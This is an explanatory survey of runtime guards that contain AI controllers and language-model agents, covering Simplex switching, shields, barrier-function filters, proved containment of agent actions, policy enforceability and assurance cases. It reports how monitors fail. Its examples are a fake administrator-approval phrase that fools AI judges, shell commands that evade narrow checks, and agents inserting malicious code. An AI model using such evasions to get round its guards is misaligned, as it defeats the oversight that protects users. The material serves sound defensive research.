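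A simple switch can also *chatter*, or alternate rapidly between controllers. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 6 m/s and the gap to the truck is 9 metres. The AI's command fails the rule, so the backup brakes hard. Half a second later, the vehicle is moving at 4 m/s with a gap of 6.5 metres. The rule now requires only 5.375 metres, so the AI regains control. If it accelerates, the speed after another half second is 5 m/s and the gap is 4.25 metres, where the rule requires 7.25, and the backup brakes hard again. The vehicle never hits the truck, but the repeated hard braking makes the ride unpleasant and wears the brakes.

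The usual way to reduce switching between the AI and the backup is to leave the backup in control until the system is well inside *R*, but the AI then controls the system less of the time.

### Shields from a safety game

Whereas Simplex depends on one particular backup, a *shield* allows any action that leaves at least one safe way to continue. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed shields for AI that learns by trial and error, to keep it safe during and after training.

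Engineers can model safety as a game between the controller and its environment. At each turn, the environment makes any move that the model permits, and then the controller chooses an action. The controller wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state. To find the states from which the controller can always win, a computer starts with every safe state and removes any where the environment can make a move after which no controller action leads to a remaining state. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the *winning region*, *W*.

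If *δ*(*s*, *e*, *a*) is the state that follows when the environment makes move *e* in state *s* and the controller chooses action *a*, the shield allows:

{*a* : *δ*(*s*, *e*, *a*) is in *W*}.

Every state in *W* has at least one such action for each move by the environment, and every allowed action leads to another state in *W*, so the same induction works. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes a shield as a winning strategy, typically one that allows more than one action. The AI can choose from the list of allowed actions, or the shield can wait for the AI's choice and replace it only if it is unsafe.

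Alshiekh and colleagues' main example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield does not let the AI open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in while nothing flows out.

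They also proved that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation that no later action could prevent. For the same model, *W* is at least as large as the recoverable set of any single backup. For instance, if the model included steering, a shield could let the vehicle get so close to the truck that only swerving would avoid it, while a backup that only brakes would have to act earlier.

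The drawback is the size of the game, since six measurements with 100 possible values each give a trillion states. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore use a coarse model that includes only what matters for safety but must still allow for everything the real environment might do.

Some shields accept a small risk instead. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of every action in every state of a small grid world and blocks those above a threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001. With a threshold above zero, the guarantee limits the probability of harm but doesn't rule it out. In another test, the threshold was zero and the shield assumed that an adversary would make the worst possible moves. Without the shield, the learning agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively and kept getting caught throughout training.

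### Barrier-function filters

A switch replaces the AI's command entirely, but sometimes a small correction would be enough. A *barrier-function filter* calculates that correction from a function *B* that gives every state a number. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, state three conditions for such a function. *B* is at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever *B* is at least zero, it also satisfies

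rate of change of *B* + *α*(*B*) ≥ 0,

where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The simplest choice is *α*(*B*) = *κB* for some positive constant *κ*. The inequality lets *B* fall, but more slowly the closer it is to zero, so it never becomes negative. The states with *B* ≥ 0 therefore form a forward-invariant set. At every moment, the filter sends the command closest to the AI's that satisfies the inequality.

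For the vehicle, *B* can be the spare distance, which is the gap minus *v*²/8. If the vehicle accelerates at *a*, the spare distance changes at a rate of −*v*(1 + *a*/4), and the inequality becomes:

*a* ≤ −4 + 4*κB*/*v*.

When there is no spare distance left, this requires full braking at 4 m/s², as the backup would, and it requires less when there is more room. At 6 m/s with a gap of 9 metres, *B* is 4.5. If *κ* is 1 per second, the limit is −1, so the filter brakes at 1 m/s². At this speed, the filter stops interfering once the gap reaches 13.5 metres, where the limit equals the AI's maximum acceleration. The filter acts earlier and less abruptly than the Simplex switch.

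A larger *κ* delays the intervention, which can be dangerous if the filter can't adjust the command continuously. With *κ* = 2, the filter would let the AI accelerate at 2 m/s² when the gap is 9 metres. If its next decision came half a second later, the vehicle would be moving at 7 m/s with 5.75 metres left and would need 6.125 metres to stop. Engineers therefore have to choose *κ* to suit the decision period, or use a discrete-time version of the inequality.

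The table compares the three methods for the vehicle travelling at 6 m/s with a 9-metre gap and a decision every half second. The shield's figure assumes a model with fine enough steps.

| Method | What engineers have to supply | AI proposes a steady speed | AI proposes 2 m/s² acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex with the worst-case rule | A verified backup, its recoverable set and a limit on what the AI can do in one period | Brakes at 4 m/s² | Brakes at 4 m/s² |
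| Shield | A finite model of every move the environment could make | Allows it | Allows no more than about 1.6 m/s² |
| Barrier-function filter, *κ* = 1 | Equations of motion and a proved barrier function | Brakes at 1 m/s² | Brakes at 1 m/s² |

The shield restricts the AI least here, but it also requires the most complete model and the most computing in advance. A filter needs no separate backup, but finding a valid *B* is difficult for complicated machines. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) add in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the filter must solve an optimisation problem at every decision. If the brakes are too weak or two constraints conflict, the problem may have no solution. Filters can also chatter when small fluctuations near the boundary turn the constraint on and off.

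Some engineers train a neural network to serve as *B* and must then prove that it satisfies the conditions. Henzinger and colleagues show why checking every state in advance takes so much computation. If the required precision takes 100 grid points along each dimension, a six-dimensional system needs 100⁶, or a trillion, points, while one path through the same space needs about 100. Their monitor therefore checks only the region that the system could reach in the near future. If the conditions fail there, it warns in time for a fail-safe response, so the system still needs a backup.

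Engineers can also do without a backup by proving that the AI controller itself keeps the system in a safe set. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) found such sets for all 45 AI-controlled systems they tried. But each proof applies only to one particular network, so this approach loses the main advantage of Simplex, that engineers can retrain the AI without repeating the proof.

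### A pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built Simplex for two physical machines controlled by neural networks. They split each machine's computer into two isolated parts so that a fault or cyber-attack on the neural network's side could not reach the monitor and backup.

The first machine balanced a pole on the end of a rotating arm. Nobody can calculate its recoverable set exactly, so the team approximated it with an ellipsoid, *xᵀPx* < 1, where *x* contains two angles and their rates of change, and the matrix *P* sets the ellipsoid's shape. The backup took over when *xᵀPx* reached 1 and kept control until it fell below 0.1, which prevented frequent switching. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards instability, the backup restored the balance, and the network resumed control.

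The monitor checked the pole's current state and did not predict the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction. They omitted it because the ellipsoid was conservative, the problem never arose in their tests, and computing time was short, with a round trip to the network and back taking up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds between commands. Without the prediction, the induction fails, because a single bad command could take the pole out of the recoverable set before the monitor's next check. The pendulum experiment therefore shows that the switching works in practice, but it does not prove that the switching would contain every possible network.

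The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a 20-metre course of corridors. Its monitor used laser distance measurements to define three zones around obstacles. The backup limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the middle one, and in the innermost it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The team set these limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

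The corridor was only about two metres wide, and full-sized zones at the sides would have caused many needless stops, so the team shrank the side zones. They justified this partly by noting that the network could not request more than 1 m/s. The protection at the sides therefore depended on a limit on the AI's output, which is the kind of assumption Simplex is meant to avoid. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's commands to as much as 2 m/s, the rover still finished the course, and the zones limited its speed at several points.

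### Several backups under injected faults

Jäger and colleagues tested how far ahead a monitor has to predict. Their wheeled robot, designed to deliver parcels along pavements, had to stay within 1 metre of its path. One of its two backup controllers drove at 1 m/s and could recover from more states, while the other drove at 1.5 m/s and usually recovered faster. The monitor left the untrusted controller in control if either backup could recover from the predicted state.

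To find the recoverable sets, the team divided the possible states into small cells and proved for each cell that the backup would return the robot to its path without letting it stray more than a metre. This took about 100 minutes of computing for each backup. They computed the sets separately for different path curvatures, so that the monitor would not have to allow for the sharpest bend when the robot was on a gentle one.

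They then injected faults that reversed the untrusted controller's steering. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, the monitor predicted one 0.05-second step ahead. The robot stayed within a metre in all 4,000 runs, deviating by at most 0.98 metres. Having two backups gave the untrusted controller slightly more freedom. It strayed 0.44 metres on average before the monitor intervened, compared with 0.41 metres with one backup alone and 0.39 metres with the other.

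One step was not enough when the team added wheel slip and sensor noise to the simulation, or when they used the real robot:

| Prediction time | Largest deviation in the more realistic simulation | Largest deviation of the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The figures are the worst results on circular paths across the settings tested. With a 0.5-second prediction, each backup kept the real robot within a metre when used alone, but using the two together failed in 3 of 43 interventions. The failures happened when the monitor switched directly to the faster backup. Only the 0.75-second prediction prevented every violation.

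The induction was sound, but the real robot did not move as the equations predicted. A longer prediction makes the monitor intervene earlier, which leaves a margin for such errors. Jäger and colleagues chose the prediction length by experiment, so the evidence for the real robot is statistical. With a 0.75-second prediction, the robot went through 70 interventions without a violation. If these count as independent trials, the violation rate is at most about 4 percent per intervention, with 95 percent confidence.

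Finally, they let a neural network, trained to imitate human driving, follow a path on an urban test track. The monitor predicted 0.6 seconds ahead. Over three runs, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres from the path, and the backups took over about once per run, for around a second each time. These figures exclude the start and end of each run, where breaks in the path triggered the backups. In this case the AI lost little performance. The monitor took an average of 0.03 milliseconds per decision, and at most 4.13 of the 50 milliseconds available.

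### Obstacles that the network fails to see

The switching rule for the vehicle assumes that the monitor knows how far away the truck is. If that distance came from the same network that controls the vehicle, a missed truck would defeat the AI and the guard together. *Perception Simplex*, an earlier design that Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, extend, therefore gives the guard its own obstacle detector. This detector uses laser measurements and geometry, with no learning. It is certain to detect a stationary obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

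*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the detection method. This gives a distance at which detection is certain, and from that a maximum speed at which the vehicle can always stop in time.

The detector finds obstacles but does not identify which lane they are in, so the guard can stop the vehicle for a car parked in the next lane. To reduce these needless stops, Bansal and colleagues let the guard use the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The guard still brakes for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane. It only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, and it ignores anything further away.

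They tested this in a driving simulator by making the network miss a stationary obstacle. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the vehicle's lane and ten times with it in the next lane. With the obstacle in its own lane, the vehicle crashed in every run without a guard and in none with either guard. With the obstacle in the next lane, nothing crashed, but the guards differed in how often they let the vehicle finish:

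| Design | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| Perception Simplex | 1 of 10 | 15.3 seconds |
| Synergistic Simplex with lane estimates | 7 of 10 | 15.1 seconds |

Perception Simplex prevented the vehicle from finishing in nine runs where there was no danger. The simulation ended whenever the vehicle came to a complete stop, so some of these failures might have been only delays in practice. The simulation also had no other traffic, and a needless stop on a busy road could itself be dangerous. The proof assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors.

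Using the lane estimates also weakens the protection. Bansal and colleagues prove that their guard still works if the network misses an obstacle but gets the lanes right. If it gets both wrong, the guard may conclude that a truck in the vehicle's lane is in the next one. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane error causes a failure by itself, *f*₂ the probability that an uncorrected missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the guard. When both errors occur, the probabilities of failure are:

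- *f*₁ with Perception Simplex
- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with Synergistic Simplex
- *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ with no guard

With invented values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, these come to 10, about 50 and 91 percent. Bansal and colleagues argue that neither design's guarantee covers the comparison, because a vehicle with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. But the guard no longer protects against every output the network could produce. How much this matters depends on how often the two errors occur together. Their proof requires only that neither output feeds into the other. In their test, both outputs came from a single network using the same camera and laser data, so glare or heavy rain could plausibly corrupt both at once.

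Their other improvement doesn't have this weakness. When the guard rejects a command, it sends the AI the obstacle's location and lets it propose another command. The new command has to pass the same check, and if it fails, the guard brakes as before. In a separate simulator, where the planning software could use this information, the vehicle completed its route in 29 of 39 runs with a missed obstacle in its own lane. Success depended on the planner starting to change lanes before the vehicle came close enough for the guard to brake.

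## Proving limits on what an AI agent's software can do

An *AI agent* is a language model that works through a task by requesting actions, such as opening a file or sending an email, which ordinary software carries out. The software returns the result of each action, and the model chooses the next one. At the company that makes aircraft brackets, for example, an agent might read drawings from a project folder and run a stress-analysis program on them. It could also overwrite an approved drawing or send a customer's designs to the wrong address.

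The software between an AI model and the systems it acts on can serve as the guard, much as the switch does in a Simplex vehicle. The proof is easier than for a vehicle in one respect: the guard's code directly determines whether a file opens, so the proof doesn't have to account for physical parts such as brakes and tyres.

### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney's method, *containment verification*, starts from a fixed list of *typed actions*, each with a name and arguments of a stated kind, such as "read the file at this path". The proof assumes the AI could return any action on the list, with any arguments, at any step. So engineers can replace the model without repeating the proof, as with Simplex.

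The policy for the bracket agent might let it read only files in the project folder, run only two approved programs and take at most 50 steps. When the software is in state *s* and the AI requests action *a*, the software produces an event *e*, such as opening a file, and moves to state *s*′. A refused request produces an event with no outside effect. The policy is a yes-or-no test on each step, written Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′).

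Real software contains many details that don't matter to the policy, so the proof has two stages. The first concerns an *abstract machine*, which records only the information needed to check the policy, in this case the files read, the programs run and the number of steps. The machine has its own states *m*, events *f* and policy Φ. Engineers prove that its every step satisfies Φ, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses.

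The second stage is a *refinement proof*, which connects the abstract machine to the implementation. It uses a relation *R*(*m*, *s*), meaning that the two states correspond, and shows that:

1. The starting states correspond.
2. If *R*(*m*, *s*) holds and the implementation moves from *s* to *s*′ on action *a*, the abstract machine can move from *m* to some *m*′ on the same action, with a matching event, and *R*(*m*′, *s*′) holds.
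3. Whenever two steps match in this way and the abstract one satisfies Φ, the implementation's step satisfies Π.

The theorem is that, for any AI and every step *n*,

Π(*s*ₙ, *a*ₙ, *e*ₙ, *s*ₙ₊₁) holds.

The proof is by induction. The two machines start in corresponding states. If they still correspond after *n* steps and the AI chooses *a*ₙ, the second condition gives the abstract machine a matching step, and the two machines correspond again after it. Repeating this builds a run of the abstract machine with exactly the AI's actions. Every step of that run satisfies Φ, so by the third condition every step of the implementation satisfies Π.

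This is a containment property, and it limits the agent's real effects only under complete mediation, the assumption that every effect the agent can have on the world passes through the guard. As before, dominance follows only for harms that the policy rules out completely. For example, if no permitted action can upload anything, the policy rules out leaking a drawing by uploading it.

### The PocketFlow test

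Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines for building agents. They modelled its main loop with four types of action and proved that the agent reads files only under a specified folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and stays within a maximum number of steps. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and compiled the verified program to Python.

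Such proofs have usually taken experts a lot of work, so Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs. A model that can see the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code already does. To prevent this, an *information barrier* hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property. Each specification then had to pass three quality checks:

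- Dafny can read it and finds no type errors within 30 seconds.
- Verification fails if the proof is emptied of its content.
- Verification fails if a language model plants a plausible error in the proof.

The team made four runs, with and without the barrier, on two example workflows, one that read files and one that looked up documents to answer questions. Every path through the workflows passed the three checks, and Dafny proved every final obligation in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. When the team sent the compiled program a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, the program recorded only permitted events.

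The method works on a very small program, and checking the proofs takes little compute. Moon and Varshney have not yet tried it on larger frameworks with dozens of action types.

### A safety condition that checked nothing

One of the specifications that passed all three checks had a serious flaw. The policy in the document workflow was supposed to control which documents the agent opened, but the template for safety conditions had no entry for documents, only for tool calls.

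With the barrier, the language model treated each document as a tool call and so required every document to be on the approved list. Without the barrier, the model had information showing that documents were not tool calls, and it left the list of tool calls empty. The condition "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" then held in every state because there were no tool calls. The condition was therefore *vacuously true* and placed no limit on which documents the agent could open.

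The quality checks missed this because they tested other parts of the proof, such as whether the step count agreed with the recorded history. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that, for each safety condition, the program can reach at least one state where the condition has something to apply to. The flaw was absent from the run with the barrier only because the meaning of "tool call" was stretched there, which no check would have caught either.

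Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that if policies can use two counters that go both up and down, no program can always tell whether a given policy ever forbids an action. A program can always tell this for a simpler policy language, in which counters only go up and each test compares one counter with a fixed number. The simpler language still covers spending caps and quotas, so people who write safety policies have a good reason to keep to it.

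### Rules that a guard can and cannot enforce

Ray also works out which policies a guard can enforce when it must decide before each action and can't undo actions. Any violation of such a policy must occur at a definite point in the history of actions, and the guard must be able to compute from that history whether the next action would violate the policy.

| Rule | Can a guard enforce it? |
|---|---|
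| Read only files in the project folder | Yes, from the path in the request |
| Run only approved programs | Yes, from a list |
| Stop after 50 steps | Yes, with a counter |
| Pay no supplier more than a daily limit | Yes, with running totals and a trusted clock |
| Send no personal data to outsiders | Only as reliably as something can recognise personal data |
| Follow every payment with a confirmation | No |
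| Give sound medical or engineering advice | No |

A guard can't enforce the confirmation rule because no finite history violates it. However long the agent has waited, the confirmation could still come. The guard can't take the payment back, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed. A company could instead adopt a different rule that requires confirmation before payment, which a guard can enforce.

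The rule on personal data depends on a judge that makes mistakes, usually another AI model. Ray tested 23 such judges on 132 short instructions, of which 35 were violations. When he calibrated one of the better judges to miss no more than 10 percent of violations, it blocked 78 percent of the harmless instructions, partly because there were so few violations to calibrate on. For 8 of 11 judges, adding a short phrase that claimed an administrator's approval raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points. This weakness is harder to fix with more data. A check on a file path doesn't have it, because the check doesn't depend on the surrounding text.

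Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness from their method because it depends on what the AI's words mean. The same goes for advice. A guard can check that a medication order names a listed drug, stays within a dose limit and has a doctor's approval, but the drug may still be wrong for the patient. The proved part of *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but doesn't check whether the reviewer judged correctly. In Tan's framework, a wrong order that passes every check adds to γ, the share of admitted outputs whose faults the formal property misses.

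A guard also cannot make an agent do what it should. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) found that the failures remaining with a guard of this kind in place were omissions. A hospital agent that never forwards an urgent test result breaks none of the enforceable rules in the table.

### Narrow actions and general commands

The strength of a containment proof depends on how narrow the agent's actions are. If an action is "read the file at this path", the guard can check which file the agent is requesting. But an action such as "run this command" in a *shell*, a program that runs typed commands, can take a whole program as its argument. A command that seems to format a report could also delete a folder. Moon and Varshney's theorem would still apply, but the guarantee would be only as strong as the restrictions on the shell.

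One response is to refuse such commands. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote a guard in Lean, another language with a proof checker. The guard allows a request only if some permission covers it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and the evaluation produces no errors. They proved that the program implements this rule exactly. In their security tests, 13 percent of the requests the guard stopped used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands.

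Another response is to run the command and watch what it does. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. The guard uses these records to infer which files the command read, copied or tried to send, and makes the command's changes permanent only if the policy allows them.

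The guard also tracks where data goes, because actions that are each permitted can be harmful together. If an agent copies a confidential inventory into a harmless report, the guard treats the report as confidential and blocks an upload command that it would have allowed before the copying. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most existing systems verify single actions and that none reliably verifies whole tasks at scale.

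Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that their policy keeps secret data on local machines through any sequence of modelled actions. They tested the step that infers those actions from the operating system's records, but did not prove it correct. The table uses recorded runs of coding agents to compare the guard with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
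|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode with its default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

These are only the runs in which the guard could trace every action. It can block background processes and databases, but it can't yet trace what happens inside them. The team also refined the policy using benchmark runs, so new kinds of attack might succeed more often. They estimate that 28 percent of runs in one benchmark and 22 percent in the other require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. For example, an agent might insert malicious code into a file it has permission to edit.

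Shell programs also caused trouble for *MAGS* (2026), which uses AI to translate agents' outputs into a form that Dafny can check. All 220 outputs passed Dafny's check, including 100 shell programs, but an independent safety check gave a different result for some of the shell programs. The proofs are reliable only if the model of what each command does is accurate.

### A limit on risk for any agent

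When the effects of an action are uncertain, a guard can limit the probability of harm instead. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, describe the agent's situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files. For each situation *s*, the guard has a list of allowed actions, which always includes stopping. The worst possible probability of harm within *k* actions is

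*V*ₖ(*s*) = the maximum, over allowed actions *a*, of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*ₖ₋₁(*s*′),

where the sum runs over the possible next situations *s*′, and *V* is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 once the agent has stopped safely. Because nobody knows the probabilities *P*, Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and use the worst values that the logs don't rule out. If the logs contain too few examples of an action, they assume that it could lead to any outcome on a list that engineers supply. The resulting limit applies, with 95 percent confidence, to every agent behind the guard.

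One guard was tested with seven controllers, six of them language models, in a simulated file system. Without the guard, the controllers ranged from never causing harm to causing it in 84.7 percent of episodes. With it, none caused harm in 1,050 episodes. The guarantee depends on the chosen facts capturing everything in the history that affects what happens next. Logs can disprove this assumption but can't confirm that it holds.

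### What happens to usefulness

In the same experiment, the guard raised one model's success rate from 3.3 to 38.7 percent. The model kept requesting permissions too early, and when the guard refused, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. But the smallest model, at its most predictable setting, completed no tasks with or without the guard.

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) found a similar benefit in customer-management software. Each action had a *typed contract*, which set out its inputs, the permissions it needed and the checks to run before it took effect. With all the checks on, the agent completed 23 of 25 tasks and took no unsafe actions. With several of them off, it completed 17 and took two unsafe actions. One reason was that the checks returned useful error messages. When a request lacked an email address and phone number, the full system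 named the missing fields, and the agent fixed the problem in one round instead of the three it needed without that message.

Both unsafe actions changed the wrong customer's record. The user had permission to make the change and the request was well formed, so checks on permissions and format could not have caught the error. To prevent this, the full system lists the customers who match a name and asks the user to choose one, but this worked in only three of four ambiguous cases.

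This is weak evidence about safety-critical systems. The experiment tested an agent in business software, used GPT-4o-mini, which is a small and now old model, and ran each scenario once. Sohail and Haider also designed many of the scenarios to provoke failures. Both versions used typed actions, so the experiment measures the effect of the checks, not of replacing a general shell with a narrow list of actions. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) adds support for the main finding. It reports that simple checks before each action can raise task success by preventing unnoticed data errors that would make a task impossible to finish.

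In other tests, the guard reduced task success. On a customer-service benchmark, Sankar and colleagues' agents made at least 33 forbidden changes without the guard and none with it. They completed 72.7 percent of tasks without the guard, 68.9 percent when it refused requests without explanation and 70.9 percent when it explained its refusals. On another benchmark, where the guard let agents read records but not change them, success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent.

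An agent can also have a low violation rate while doing very little. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into guards, reports that the share of one agent's changes that violated policy on airline tasks fell from 86.9 to 7.1 percent. But the number of changes fell from 413 to 28, as the guard refused 250 attempts.

### Mandatory checks and weighted scores

A guard that runs several checks needs a rule for combining them. With *mandatory checks*, it allows an action only if every check passes. With a *weighted score*, it adds up signs of risk and allows the action if the total is low enough:

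*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … < *τ*,

where *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on measure different risks, the weights *w* are positive and *τ* is the threshold for refusal. The difference is that a low risk on one measure can make up for a high risk on another.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) takes an example from a software vendor's documentation, in which a risk score combines three weights (0.45, 0.30 and 0.25) and blocks messages at a threshold of 0.6. A message with an 85 percent probability of being an attempt to obtain someone's password, and no other risk, scores only 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.38 and gets through. Zabolotnii then tested the score and a set of mandatory checks on constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed a change to a file. Of 63 changes that the guard should have blocked, the score with the vendor's settings let through 56 and the mandatory checks let through none.

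He also proves when the two rules agree. Suppose each signal is either 0 or 1, and each one appears alone in at least one case. The rules then make the same decision in every case exactly when *τ* is no larger than the smallest weight, because any single signal is then enough for a refusal. If *τ* is larger than some weight, a case with only that signal passes the scoring rule but fails a mandatory check. With the vendor's weights, *τ* would have to be 0.25 or less. A score can therefore replace mandatory checks only if engineers set it so that no signal can offset another.

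For a medication order, a mandatory check could require an up-to-date list of the patient's other drugs. If the list is out of date, the agent has to refresh it before continuing, however confident it is in the order. But refusing an order can also do harm by delaying treatment, so the hospital still needs a safe fallback.

Neither rule can detect a problem that no check covers. Zabolotnii had another company's AI model write 124 new cases without seeing the guard. The mandatory checks and the best-tuned score admitted the same 35 of the 79 bad changes. Some of these involved fake passwords or problems outside the guard's intended scope. But both rules also admitted 16 of the 62 changes that the checks were supposed to catch.

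## Arguing that a learned component is safe with an assurance case

A guard can enforce only what someone has written as a check, and much of what makes a system safe is hard to write that way. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from intensive care. Under the standard procedure, a nurse must have a written prescription before giving a drug through a drip. In an emergency, the doctor may tell the nurse to give the drug immediately, and the doctor writes the prescription afterwards. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first would follow the official rule but delay urgent treatment for some patients.

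Habli and colleagues argue that safety always depends on the setting. A person overseeing an AI reduces the risk only if the organisation lets staff disagree with the AI. Data depends on the setting too, so a model that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients can go wrong in another hospital simply because that hospital has fewer beds and admits only sicker people.

Engineers can gather evidence about these matters, although no formula covers them. An assurance case sets out the reasoning so that other people can check it and judge whether the evidence is good enough.

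### From nuclear reactors to neural networks

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator argues that its plant meets it. Safety cases were part of a move away from checking that operators had followed detailed rules. The operator usually knows the plant best, and detailed rules fall behind when technology changes quickly.

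Other British industries followed after accidents of their own. Offshore oil and gas did so after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988. High-rise housing is the latest, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

Part of the appeal of safety cases is that machine learning changes faster than the rules for it. But Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can become mere paperwork, and that nobody has robust evidence of how well they work as a form of regulation.

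### How to read a safety case

A safety case starts from a *claim*, a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector finds stalled trucks in time". Engineers usually divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with *evidence*, such as test results, measurements or expert review records. The *argument* is the reasoning from the evidence or smaller claims to the larger claim. The *context* is the use and setting that the claim covers. An *assumption* is a statement that engineers accept as true without supporting it in the case.

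Engineers often draw an assurance case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In one common notation, claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), the argument connecting each claim to its support goes in a box between them.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) calls a claim a *goal* and a reference to evidence a *solution*. A *strategy* explains how the engineers divided a goal into smaller ones, for instance one for each hazard. Context, assumptions and justifications appear beside the goals and strategies they apply to. A small diamond marks a goal that still needs support. A black square on a link shows that a separate argument explains why readers should trust that link.

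Both notations help a reviewer find a missing step, but they don't show whether the steps are sound. Engineers can reuse the structure of an earlier case as a *pattern*, a partly completed tree with blanks for details such as the system's name and hazards.

### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known argument patterns for learned components. AMLAS is a method for building the assurance case alongside the component, mainly for models that finish learning from labelled examples before deployment. At the end of each of its six stages, the team completes a pattern that turns the stage's results into part of the argument. The team may return to an earlier stage in light of later results.

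In the first stage, the team sets the scope by listing which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must help to meet. For example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify and locate the pedestrians on or near the crossing. If another part of the system would catch a mistake, the team can demand less of the component. In the argument, the team records its assumption that the requirements for the whole system are correct, because justifying them is part of the wider safety case.

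In the second stage, the team translates these requirements into measurable properties of the model. For example, the box the model draws around a pedestrian might have to be no more than 10 percent larger than necessary in any direction. The team needs requirements for performance and for robustness to conditions such as poor light. It must also produce evidence that these are the right requirements. Experts can review them, or engineers can simulate a car whose detector meets them and see whether the car is safe.

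In the third stage, the team writes down what the data must be like and why that would be enough, under the headings of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. It then produces three separate data sets, a log of how it made them and the results of checking them. Completeness quickly becomes difficult. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction faces 16,856 combinations. No practical data set is likely to cover them all well, so the team has to identify the gaps and explain why they are tolerable. As an example of poor balance, Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting kidney failure whose training data came from a group that was 93.6 percent male.

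In the fourth stage, developers train the model on the first data set and test it on the second. They must produce the model, the test results and a log that justifies their main decisions, such as how many false alarms to accept in return for fewer misses.

The fifth stage verifies the model with the third data set, which the developers must never have seen. The people who collect this data look for realistic ways to make the model fail. They produce results for every requirement and a log showing that the tests were independent. They can also use mathematical proofs about the network, but a proof that tiny changes to the pixels don't affect its answer is little evidence of how well it works in rain.

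In the sixth stage, engineers put the model into the real system. They write a log of the errors they expect, with a safe response to each, and record the results of testing the whole system in realistic scenarios. They also arrange to monitor the assumptions made earlier. For example, if the team developed the detector for daylight, the car has to measure the light and hand over to a driver when it gets dark.

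### A complete case for a simulated car

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Its radar detects objects ahead, and a neural network uses the camera image to classify each one as a pedestrian or not.

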